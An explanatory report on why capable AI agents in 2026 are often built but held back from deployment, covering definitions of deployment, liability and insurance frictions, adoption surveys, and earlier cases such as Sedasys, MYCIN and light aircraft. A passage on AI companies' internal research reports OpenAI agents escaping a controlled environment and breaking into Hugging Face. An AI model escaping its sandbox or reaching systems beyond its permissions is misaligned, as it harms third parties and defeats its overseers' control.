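# Why capable AI agents might be built but not widely deployed

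## Building, releasing, adopting and relying on an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person, plans the steps and carries them out through software or machines, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies have built agents that write code, answer customers and assess insurance claims. Many of these agents do less than they could because their owners leave them idle, use them only inside the company, or have a person check their work before it takes effect. The reasons include the consequences of mistakes, insurance, regulation and a developer's decision to hold a model back.

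In Australia, the insurer Allianz uses a system of AI agents called Project Nemo to process online claims under 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled when a storm cut the power. Allianz's own account, *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, lists seven agents with one task each: planning the workflow, protecting the data, checking the policy, confirming that the weather matches the claim, looking for fraud, calculating the payment, and summarizing what the other agents decided. This takes under five minutes. A claims handler then reads the summary and decides whether to pay, because "payout decisions are never automated".

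Allianz says its agents have cut processing and settlement time by 80 per cent. Simple claims that used to take four days or more now close within a day, sometimes within hours. The agents need only minutes, so most of the remaining time must be spent on other steps, presumably including waiting for a human decision. These figures measure only speed. Without an error rate, nobody outside the company can tell how often the human handler overrules the agents, or whether claims could safely be settled without the handler's review.

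Nemo might not count as an agent under a strict definition. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, reserve the word for systems that take consequential actions "with limited or no human oversight". The AI developer Anthropic, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), says that no agreed definition exists and uses a looser one, defining an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. The strict definition is awkward because a system stops counting as an agent once its owner supervises it closely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the competing criteria, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. It seems better to look at the individual steps. Nemo's agents check policies and weather records without asking anyone, so they are still agents even though a person decides on the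 payment.

### What "deployed" can mean

Whether Nemo is "deployed" depends on which of at least five meanings the speaker intends. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the largest AI models, defines "deploy" as making a frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) available to a third party (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Nemo is an application, not a frontier model, but the legal definition is useful to compare with the everyday meanings.

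| Sense of "deployed" | What is true of the agent or model | Does SB 53's "deploy" cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Built | It exists and passes its tests, but no real work depends on it | No |
| Used internally (internal deployment) | The organisation that developed it puts it to work there and nowhere else | No |
| Released to selected users (restricted release) | Approved outside organisations have access | Yes, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model |
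| Generally available | Outside users have access without individual selection | Yes |
| Trusted to act unattended (unattended operation) | Its actions take effect without a person checking them first | The definition does not turn on this |

Under the statute's definition, a laboratory could set thousands of agents to work on its own code without having deployed any of them. California's legislators dealt with internal use separately. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks that come from it and send the state a summary, by default every three months. New York's amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, has the same definition and a similar duty. This narrow legal meaning is misleading in ordinary use, so "deployment" is better used to mean putting an agent to work on real tasks with real consequences, inside or outside the company that built it. "Release"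 then means the developer's decision to let people outside the company use a model.

The five senses are not stages that an agent must pass through in order. Allianz built Nemo and uses it in its own claims department without needing to offer it to another firm, though it does not let Nemo make payments. A laboratory may run agents unattended without having released any. There may also be models on open sale that no customer trusts to act alone. One model can be in two states of release at once. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that want Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply.

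An agent can also be released without customers using it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI is a "normal technology", distinguish four stages. Invention is developing new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is developing products that people and businesses can use. Adoption is when a person, team or firm decides to use a technology, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, which they expect to take decades. In the Allianz case, language models are the invention and Nemo is the innovation. The Australian business adopted Nemo when it put it on live claims. Diffusion would mean insurers in general handing small claims, and then larger ones, to such systems and reorganising their claims departments around them.

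Depth of use belongs in the last stage, reliance, because a firm can adopt an agent and use it very little. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. Their scheme is less useful for describing a developer that finishes a model but doesn't release it, so release needs to be a separate stage between innovation and adoption.

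### Where friction falls

Deployment friction is any cost, delay, legal risk or prohibition that hinders or prevents the use of a working agent. It helps to sort frictions by whose decision they affect.

Some frictions affect how a developer releases a model. When Anthropic launched an earlier pair of models in June 2026, it wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that without safeguards the model's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity could cause serious damage. It therefore released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that sent queries on some topics to a weaker model, which happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. It released Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The friction in this case was the risk of misuse, which Anthropic reduced by building safeguards.

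Buyers may hesitate to adopt a model even when it is available to everyone. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which some 60 per cent of business leaders admitted to deliberately slowing implementation for fear of errors and malfunctions, though "slowing" could mean anything from waiting a month to giving up. In another survey, over 90 per cent wanted insurance tailored to advanced AI, at a time when insurers are writing exclusions (clauses that remove a kind of loss from a policy). That demand figure deserves some caution, because many of the paper's authors work in insurance and want the industry to sell this cover.

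A firm can buy an agent and use it daily but still withhold permission to act. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. It grades autonomy by the role left to the user, who can be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Allianz's claims handler is closest to an approver. *Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil (2026), rates each system on two five-level scales, one for what it can do and one for what it is permitted to do. The paper describes two working systems, and ExxonMobil holds both one level below their technical ceiling.

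One agent finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do this on its own from start to finish, but a person approves the consequential repairs because a bad one can corrupt other data downstream. The other agent only advises engineers who must review about 20,000 field reports a year. If it recommends equipment of the wrong size and a crew installs that equipment in a well, nobody can undo the mistake.

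Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the same gap between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy they exercise. Its coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval of each action by default. New users turn off all approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 per cent. This looks like trust growing with experience, though people who reach 750 sessions are also those the tool suited from the start.

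Finally, an agent often has to work on a platform that someone else controls. Perplexity, an AI company, built an agent that shops on Amazon for its users, and Amazon objected. In March 2026 a court temporarily barred the agent from the platform, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026). In August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. It thought Amazon was unlikely to win on its claim that the agent's access broke computer-hacking law, as reported in Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. The court left that ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). These rulings concern a preliminary injunction and do not settle the dispute. They show that a third party may try to block an agent even when its developer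 has released it and users want it and let it spend their money.

A single cause can affect more than one of these stages. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm to others, can lead a developer to withhold a model and an insurer to keep the clerk.

### Why "non-technical" is a loose label

People often call these barriers non-technical to distinguish them from limits on what the agent can do. The label fits prohibitions and lawsuits reasonably well, but it fits reliability poorly. Reliability means how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent performs and how bad its failures are, as distinct from its average success rate. The level a firm requires depends on money and law as much as on software.

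Suppose a clerk's check costs 5 dollars a claim and catches every error, and a wrong payment costs the insurer 250 dollars. The check saves money only if the agent gets more than one claim in fifty wrong, since 5 divided by 250 is 2 per cent. If a wrong payment costs 50,000 dollars, checking the same agent saves money if it gets more than one claim in ten thousand wrong.

The break-even rate also depends on who bears that cost. When an agent wrongly refuses a 250-dollar claim, the customer loses the money. If complaints and lost business cost the insurer only a tenth of that, 25 dollars, its break-even rate for wrongful refusals rises to 20 per cent, which customers would not accept. A court or regulator can lower the rate by making the insurer pay more of the loss, again without any change to the software.

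Allianz's practice is consistent with this reasoning. In *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, the company reports that potential rejections of food-spoilage claims go to experienced handlers. The account does not mention a human decision on every payment, so it is unclear how much checking approvals still get. In German pet insurance, by contrast, Allianz processed 49.7 per cent of claims fully automatically in 2025. The software reads the invoice, compares it with the policy and passes doubtful cases to people. By the company's description, this system is simpler than Nemo but has more authority.

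Once the threshold is fixed, getting under it is an engineering problem. Zheng and colleagues call the gap between what an agent can do and what it is permitted to do a deliberate governance choice rather than a deficiency. Their own evidence only partly supports this. They limit each agent's chain of reasoning to three or four steps because language models are still unreliable over longer ones. Their capability scale also grades the kind of work a system can do but not how often it does that work correctly, so a system can score high and still be too unreliable to work unattended. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the "capability-reliability gap" and consider it a major barrier to useful agents.

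### Fewer deployments and less harm

Friction can reduce deployments and harm by very different amounts, though discussions of it tend to conflate the two effects. In a hypothetical population of 10,000 firms that run agents, 9,000 are careful and have one serious incident per thousand firms each year, while 1,000 are careless and have twenty per thousand. The careless firms therefore cause 20 of the 29 incidents each year. A barrier that drives away 6,000 careful firms cuts deployments by 60 per cent but incidents by only about a fifth, to 23. A barrier that stops 800 of the careless firms cuts deployments by 8 per cent and incidents by more than half, to 13.

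Both cases assume that the careful firms' agents don't prevent any harm. If some of those agents were finding security holes before attackers did, driving the firms away could increase total harm. Friction can also reduce harm without stopping any deployments, as the claims handler at Allianz does by catching the agents' mistakes. Whether friction makes people safer depends on which users it stops and what the others do, so counting deployments isn't enough to tell.

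One argument is that the costs and rules that slow adoption also slow dangerous uses, because they most affect work where errors are serious or irreversible, and that the delay gives institutions time to find failures and adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor support this view in part, holding that risks arise mainly from deployment and less from development.

Another view is that obstacles to deployment leave the risk with fewer and less careful actors, because lawsuits, insurers and regulators deter firms with money and reputations to lose but have little effect on people who have neither. Meanwhile, developers keep using their strongest agents internally, where few outsiders can see what goes wrong.

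## How widely AI agents are deployed in 2026

Both arguments rest on the premise that few organisations deploy the capable agents they could have, which is partly true. Many large companies now run agents, and programmers rely on them heavily, but outside software a person usually steps in before an agent has done much. The size of the gap depends on the survey. Figures for business use of AI in 2026 range from under a fifth of firms to nearly nine in ten, and few of them measure the use of agents.

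### What teams let their agents do

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked people who build agents how they build them and what they let the agents do. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with systems in full production and 6 running pilots. They also collected 306 survey responses and based their main results on the 86 that described an agent in production or in a pilot. Respondents could skip questions, so many percentages come from fewer than 86 answers.

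Of the 60 people who answered the question about autonomy, 68 per cent said their agent runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47 per cent said fewer than five. The respondents came from a Berkeley conference, an online course and the researchers' networks, so the sample was not random. Even a random sample of this size would have a sampling error of about 12 percentage points either way. Pan and colleagues advise against reading their percentages as fixed estimates of prevalence.

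The interviews give more detail on how the limits work. Sixteen of the 20 teams fix the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It decides only how to do each step. Another investigates faults in running software and writes a bug report for an engineer, but it cannot change the software. Other teams give the agent only the permissions of the employee using it, or let it write to a sandbox (an isolated environment) where its work must pass automatic checks before it reaches the real system. Only one team lets its agent explore freely, and only inside a sandbox.

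Several teams first deployed agents to their own staff, because mistakes do less harm there and an expert is close by. In the survey, 52 per cent of deployed agents mainly served employees and 40 per cent served outside customers.

Reliability was the main bottleneck. Thirty-eight per cent of practitioners gave top priority to "core technical performance", which also includes robustness and scalability, while 17 per cent chose compliance and 3 per cent governance. The sample favours this answer, though, because it includes only builders whose agents had reached at least a pilot. Projects that a legal department or an insurer stopped earlier aren't in the data, so the result is good evidence of the problems agents face after reaching a pilot, but poor evidence of how many agents other barriers stopped. Even among the agents that reached a pilot, five of the 20 teams said that older systems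 and their security rules had limited what the agent could do.

The study is also getting old. Its interviewees used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which are now several generations behind. Stronger models may have loosened the limits since, but switching to one doesn't automatically improve an agent. Teams reported that a new model can break an agent tuned to the old one, and some keep the old model running alongside its replacement for that reason.

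### How many organisations use agents

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics on AI, covers far more organisations in less depth. In 2025, 88 per cent of respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one business function, but in nearly every function fewer than 10 per cent reported using agents at scale. Even in IT and knowledge management, where agents were used most, about two thirds or more of respondents reported no agent use. The technology sector was ahead, with 24 per cent reporting use at scale in software engineering.

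Those figures come from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which repeated it in May and June 2026 with 1,719 respondents (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). The share of organisations that had moved agents beyond the pilot stage in at least one function rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year among those with revenue of at least a billion dollars, and stayed at 22 per cent among smaller ones. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives the shares by function as 12 per cent in IT, 11 in knowledge management, 10 in software engineering and 3 in manufacturing. Among technology companies, the share for software engineering was 31 per cent.

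Surveys by consultancies and suppliers, including several cited below, are weak evidence of how much organizations use agents. McKinsey, for example, sells advice on adopting AI, and its respondents describe their own employers. Differences within one survey, such as the gap between IT and manufacturing, are more reliable because the same bias probably affects both figures.

The US Census Bureau, which does not sell AI, asks businesses about AI in general rather than agents specifically. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey draws on about 1.2 million businesses in rotation and asks whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) put the share using AI between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026. A chart of the same data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every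 two weeks* shows that it had reached 24.6 per cent by early October. A firm that runs an AI agent is using AI, so if these answers are accurate, fewer than a quarter of American businesses were running one.

Larger firms are well ahead here too. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six most recent surveys and found that 40.7 per cent of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, against 21 to 23 per cent of firms with fewer than 20. The longer-term trend is hard to read because the survey question has changed. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and the large firms' figure went from about 12 per cent under that wording to about 30 per cent under the broader one. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", which may again make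 the figures hard to compare with earlier ones.

### Why the figures disagree

More than half of American businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The data come from customers of Ramp, a spending platform, who may not resemble businesses in general. Buying AI is also different from using it. In *AI adoption in 2026* (2026), a guide comparing the main measures, the investor Nathan Benaich points out that payment records miss free tools and count subscriptions that staff rarely open.

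Surveys of executives produce even higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69 per cent of firms actively use AI.

| What counts | Whose answers or records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | US businesses, autumn 2026 (Kent Applied, from Census data) | 24.6% |
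| Paid for an AI product during the month | Ramp's US customers, September 2026 (Benaich) | 55.9% |
| Actively uses AI | Executives in four countries (Yotzov and colleagues) | 69% |
| Regularly uses AI in at least one function | Respondents worldwide, mid-2026 (Tinkoff and colleagues) | Nearly 90% |
| Scaling chatbots across the organisation | The same respondents | 47% |
| Scaling AI agents across the organisation | The same respondents | About 20% |

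The last three rows come from the same respondents, so they show most clearly how much the definition matters. The share falls by roughly half between any use and chatbots at scale, and by more than half again between chatbots and software that takes actions. About two in ten respondents said their organisation was scaling coding agents, but only one in ten reported scaling agents in software engineering. Some of them probably don't think of a coding tool as an agent.

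Survey results also differ depending on whether they count firms or workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a special set of Census questions that about 117,000 businesses answered between November 2025 and early 2026. It found that 18 per cent of firms used AI, or 32 per cent when firms were weighted by number of employees. The weighted figure is higher because firms with 250 or more employees make up only 0.9 per cent of American firms but 56.2 per cent of employment, according to TechInformed.

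An Atlanta Fed survey of about 1,000 firms found a widely noticed adoption rate of close to 80 per cent. John Haltiwanger, one of the economists behind the Census paper, explains in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that this figure was also weighted by employment. But weighting raises the Census figure only from 18 to 32 per cent. The remaining gap of about 45 points must have another cause, perhaps a looser question or a different mix of respondents. The Census figure is also weakened by a low response rate, with only about one business in ten replying.

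A company can count as an AI adopter while automating very little of its work. Suppose an estate agency with ten staff pays for one chatbot subscription. About once a week, someone asks the chatbot to improve the wording of a property listing, then reads, corrects and posts the result. This automates only part of a first draft. The agency would still count as an adopter in Ramp's data because it paid, and in the Census survey because it used AI for marketing within the past two weeks. Its owner could also truthfully tell McKinsey that it regularly uses AI in one function.

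Much AI adoption seems to be limited to helping workers with tasks. Bonney and colleagues found that writing and editing was workers' most common use of generative AI, at 85 per cent, and that 66 per cent of the firms using AI used it only to assist with tasks. Among firms that had replaced any tasks, 71 per cent had replaced only a small number. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over three years.

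Surveys can also miss some AI use. In 6.8 per cent of firms, workers used AI for their tasks but the firm did not report using it, according to TinyFish's *AI diffusion through two channels*, an account of the Census paper. The mismatch may arise partly because one question covered two weeks and the other six months. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) believe that most organisations have agents running without approval, but they give no data.

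### Where agents do more of the work

Software engineering is the clearest exception to the cautious pattern. At companies with revenue of at least a billion dollars, 31 per cent of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation was scaling coding agents. Nearly a third of all respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with these tools. This suggests real dependence, because the firm now has to maintain what the agent wrote. According to Stanford HAI, computer and mathematical work made up close to 40 per cent of the use of Anthropic's Claude models throughout 2025.

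Code is unusually easy to check, because a team can see whether a program compiles and run tests on it within minutes. Pan and colleagues contrast this with the agent that prepares insurance approvals, whose mistakes may appear only later, as a financial loss or a delay for a patient. A team that gets quick warnings of failure can let an agent run for longer before anyone looks. That may be one reason experienced users of Claude Code so often let it act without approving each step.

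Research inside AI companies is another likely exception, but business surveys measure it poorly because the Census Bureau counts an AI developer as one firm however many agents it runs. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a controlled environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. They could hardly have done so if a person had been approving every action, so OpenAI evidently let agents run unattended in at least some of its internal testing. The incident does not show how much of OpenAI's research its agents carry out.

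Consumer use is wide but uneven. Generative AI reached about 53 per cent of people aged 18 to 64 within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet did. According to Stanford HAI, American users in early 2026 valued it at an average of 125 dollars a month more than they paid, but the median was only 11.40 dollars, so a minority of users apparently get most of the benefit. Much of this use is also conversational. In November 2025, people handed over a whole task in 45 per cent of conversations on Claude's consumer service and worked through it with the model in 52 per cent.

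### Lawyers, accountants and clinicians

Professionals outside software have taken to AI faster than to agents. The Information's *‘Skeptical’ Lawyers Highlight Growing Pains of AI Agents* reports that many executives expect white-collar workers, especially those who aren't software engineers, to need time to learn to use the newest tools well. Yet in Stanford HAI's figures, 58 per cent of respondents in business, legal and professional services reported using AI for knowledge management (finding and organising what the firm already knows). No other combination of industry and function was higher. A lawyer can read a document the software finds before relying on it, so this work requires much less trust than letting an agent file something with a court.

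The gap between using AI and using agents is wider in accounting. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites a late 2024 KPMG survey in which 71 per cent of 2,900 companies used AI in corporate finance. A 2025 Deloitte poll of finance and accounting professionals found that only 13.5 per cent of their firms were using agentic AI. The polls sampled different groups, so the exact difference means little, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

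In medicine, the insurance-approval agent uses a second model that scores how confident it is in each answer. Experts review the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest, so some answers presumably pass without an expert reading them.

### After the incidents of summer 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face gave firms a reason to restrict agents. Two months later, Business Standard reported that companies were limiting what agents could do and which systems they could reach, and setting rules for when a person had to intervene. Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI described the choice between one agent with full access and several specialised agents, each with a narrow scope so that a wrong decision does less damage. Arun Ramchandran, who runs the engineering firm QBurst, thought most businesses should use cheaper and less capable models for now.

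It is harder to show that the incident caused this caution. The article's main numbers come from a survey of 500 large companies that Infosys and HfS Research published earlier in the year. Almost 60 per cent said their most advanced agents performed simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12 per cent were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. These answers probably describe limits that firms set before July.

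The Census measure of business AI use rose from 19.8 per cent at the start of May to 24.6 per cent in early October. The Census question did not distinguish agents from chatbots, so some firms may have withdrawn agents while others took up chatbots. The reporting, however, describes firms keeping their agents and narrowing the agents' permissions.

In late 2026, AI agents are widely available, but adoption is uneven and they rarely run without human supervision. The premise that capable agents go undeployed is weakest for coding at large technology companies and strongest for work that nobody can quickly check.

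## Earlier technologies that worked and were held back

Some earlier technologies did well in tests, or in years of ordinary use, and then stalled partly for reasons other than performance. Four are useful comparisons for AI agents: a machine that sedated hospital patients, a 1970s program that chose antibiotics, American light aircraft, and self-driving cars. All four faced more than one obstacle, but a different one stands out in each case.

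### Sedasys and the anaesthetists

In 2000 Johnson & Johnson began work on Sedasys, a machine to sedate patients with propofol during colonoscopies and upper endoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel and the stomach). Propofol acts and wears off quickly, but a little too much can stop a patient breathing, and its American label allows only people trained in general anaesthesia to give it. With Sedasys, a nurse could give the drug under the direction of the doctor doing the examination.

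The team entered a dose rate, and Sedasys delivered a first dose over three minutes, followed by a steady infusion. It tracked breathing, blood oxygen, heart rate and blood pressure, and periodically prompted the patient to squeeze a handset. If oxygen or breathing dropped, it reduced or stopped the drug, but only a person could raise the dose.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes the main trial, which took place at eight sites in 2007. Researchers randomly assigned 1,000 patients to Sedasys or to usual care, in which a nurse gave an older sedative, midazolam, with an opioid. The main safety score combined how often, how long and how far a patient's blood oxygen fell below 90 per cent, so lower scores were better. Colonoscopy patients averaged 17.8 with Sedasys and 98.8 with usual care. Those given Sedasys also recovered faster,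 in under three minutes on average compared with more than six. The safety difference was smaller in upper endoscopy and may have been due to chance.

These are good results, but the trial compared the machine with a nurse using a different drug, not with an anaesthetist using propofol. Some of the advantage, especially the faster recovery, probably came from the drug. Sedasys patients also became more deeply sedated than intended more often (12 of 496, against 5 of 504). Chance could explain a difference that small, but deep sedation is an emergency that anaesthetists are trained to handle and these nurses were not.

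An advisory panel voted 8 to 2 in 2009 to recommend approving Sedasys with conditions, but the FDA rejected it in 2010 (Tsikitas, *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*), and the company appealed. The agency objected to the episodes of deep sedation and to an untested training programme. It approved Sedasys in May 2013, still relying mainly on the 2007 trial but with changed conditions. Staff had to take a course developed by an independent body, patients had to be adults who were healthy or only mildly ill, and an anaesthesia professional had to be on site for emergencies.

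That last condition weakened the financial case. An anaesthetist could add up to 2,000 dollars to the price of a colonoscopy, while Sedasys cost 150 to 200 dollars per procedure, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *Sedation device could replace doctors* (2015). Becker's ASC's *Anesthesiologists Battle Cost-Saving Colonoscopy Sedation Device* put the anaesthetist's charge at 600 to 2,000 dollars. Only a hospital that would otherwise have paid an anaesthetist could save that money. ProMedica Toledo Hospital in Ohio was short of anaesthetists and had mostly used midazolam, so for many patients the machine was an added cost. The hospital hoped to recover the money through faster turnover, by fitting two or three more procedures a day into each colonoscopy suite, which had been handling 15.

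Anaesthetists had lobbied against Sedasys for years, arguing that no machine could match their skill or cope with an emergency. Once approval looked likely, their professional body stopped opposing it outright and pressed for restrictive guidelines. The company's manager for the product described the permitted use as "very narrow, which is comforting to anesthesiologists".

Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System For Healthy Patients* (2013) estimated that 15 million Americans were candidates for these procedures. Two years later, four hospitals were using the machine. In March 2016 the company withdrew it, saying it wanted to focus on faster-growing products. Gapinski's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* notes that the company had announced about 3,000 job cuts in its medical device business shortly before.

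People still disagree about why Sedasys failed. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study*, part of a US government collection of failed innovations, lists anaesthetists' opposition first. Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, blame the machine's limitations. They say it could lower the dose by itself but not raise it, its dosing schedule was too slow for short examinations, and moderate sedation satisfied neither patients nor staff. Both are anaesthetists and may be biased, but the trial data partly support them, as staff gave at least one extra dose by hand in 77 per cent of the Sedasys colonoscopies.

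Doctors in the trial rated their satisfaction with Sedasys at about 92 out of 100, against 76 for midazolam. But by the time Sedasys reached hospitals, midazolam was no longer the usual alternative. Anaesthesia services took part in 16.7 per cent of American outpatient colonoscopies in 2006 and 58.1 per cent in 2015, according to *Developments in procedural sedation for adults*. Many doctors had presumably grown used to deeper sedation than Sedasys was allowed to provide. Before the launch, Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014) warned in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation* that examinations often need deep sedation and that the machine might raise costs.

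The anaesthesia profession failed to prevent the approval of Sedasys, but hospitals could use the machine only where the specialists it was supposed to replace were close at hand. The FDA was willing to drop that rule if a study of 7,430 patients showed that anaesthesia professionals almost never had to step in. Virginia Mason, an early adopter in Seattle, had performed over 14,000 colonoscopies and upper endoscopies in 2013, according to HealthLeaders, so a few such hospitals could have supplied enough patients fairly quickly. But hospitals had to adopt Sedasys first, and the rule gave them less reason to. An AI agent could get stuck in the same way if its owner insists on a human check until the agent has a record of working without one.

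### MYCIN and the busy doctor

MYCIN, a program built by researchers at Stanford University in the 1970s, never reached regulatory review. It was designed to advise doctors on treating serious infections before a laboratory had identified the microbe. It used rules supplied by specialists, each linking a set of findings to a likely cause. The doctor answered a series of questions, and the program determined which organisms the treatment had to cover and selected drugs suited to the patient's age, allergies and kidney function. It could also explain its reasoning.

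In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested the computer program MYCIN on ten difficult meningitis cases chosen by a physician unfamiliar with its methods. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each recommended a treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that a computer had written some.

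The judges found 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5 per cent for the five specialists and 30 per cent for the student. MYCIN's prescriptions also covered the microbe responsible in every treatable case. MYCIN beat the best specialist by only 2 ratings out of 80, so the test is better evidence that it matched specialists than that it outperformed them. The judges often disagreed with each other. In one case, four of them would have prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug and marked its answer unacceptable.

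By the time this evaluation appeared, Stanford had stopped developing MYCIN. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, a review by the program's builders, the team never tried it on hospital wards as planned and retired its medical knowledge base in 1978. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives their reasons: there was good evidence that doctors often chose antibiotics badly, but most were satisfied with their own choices and felt no need for advice.

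MYCIN was also tedious to use. A doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the shared computer was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. The builders considered linking MYCIN to the laboratory machines but lacked the resources. They also had reasons within the project for not deploying it. Two medical experts were leaving Stanford, money for expanding the knowledge base was hard to find, and the researchers had become more interested in designing a better program. New antibiotics then made MYCIN's advice outdated within five years.

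*Artificial Intelligence Based Approaches to Identify Molecular Determinants of Exceptional Health*, a later account, attributes MYCIN's failure to reach patients to legal concerns as well as slow data entry. Yu and colleagues had mentioned legal implications only as an open question, and the builders do not include them among the main barriers. The builders' account deserves more weight because they made the decision, though they had some interest in saying that the program's advice wasn't the problem.

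Their next program, ONCOCIN, offers a rough test of that explanation. It helped Stanford doctors manage chemotherapy. Before building it, the team studied how information moved through the cancer clinic. The program replaced a form that doctors already filled in by hand. Entering the information at the terminal took 5 to 7 minutes, and the program printed the notes and test orders doctors needed anyway. They learned to use it in half an hour. ONCOCIN entered limited use in May 1981, less than three years after MYCIN was retired.

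This supports the workflow explanation, but other differences may also have mattered. Chemotherapy already followed written protocols, which made the advice easier to encode, and cancer specialists had helped to build the program. The ability to explain its advice, however, was not enough to get a program adopted. Doctors ranked that ability as the most important requirement in a survey the team carried out around 1980, and MYCIN had it.

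*Barriers to and Facilitators of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Health Care*, a recent review, finds that AI systems still fail to spread when they do not fit existing work. Connecting these systems remains difficult even when the data are electronic. Edward Shortliffe, who created MYCIN, told *Scientific American* that separate medical records may not use the same terms.

### Light aircraft and the 1994 Act

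There was little doubt that light aircraft worked. Americans had flown them for decades, and more than 160,000 single-engine piston aircraft were in active use around 1990. Yet American manufacturers' annual shipments of general aviation aircraft (civil aircraft not flown by airlines) fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Shipments of small piston-engine planes fell most sharply.

Aircraft manufacturers blamed lawsuits for the fall in sales. After a crash, victims or their families could sue the manufacturer even if the plane was 30 years old and several owners had maintained it. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) estimates that liability expenses rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986, and that this cut sales of new aircraft by 90 per cent. The manufacturers' trade association put the industry's annual bill for claims and legal defence at 210 million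 dollars in the 1980s, up from 24 million in 1978. That is also a rise of 775 per cent, so the paper's figure may come from the same industry data.

Such costs can be self-reinforcing, because old aircraft generate the claims while buyers of new aircraft pay for them. Higher prices reduce sales, which leaves fewer aircraft to spread the cost over. Spreading 210 million dollars over the 18,000 aircraft of 1978 would have added about 11,700 dollars to the price of each, while spreading it over 2,000 aircraft would add 105,000 dollars.

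Other explanations include the recession and very high interest rates of the early 1980s, and the large stock of used light aircraft available to buyers. *A Policy Investigation of Product Liability in the U.S. General Aviation Manufacturing* (1993) acknowledged several possible causes and reported only that people "claimed" liability was the largest. Fuel prices look like a weaker explanation. The overview *The General Aviation Industry* found that the Arab oil embargo and the price rises after it had little effect, though that finding may not cover the second oil shock of 1979.

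In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which barred most claims against the manufacturer of a small aircraft once the aircraft was 18 years old. Annual shipments then rose to 2,816 by 2000, according to FlightGlobal's *Congressional watchdog says legislation has helped GA manufacturing to recover*. That was three times the 1994 figure but only 16 per cent of the 1978 peak.

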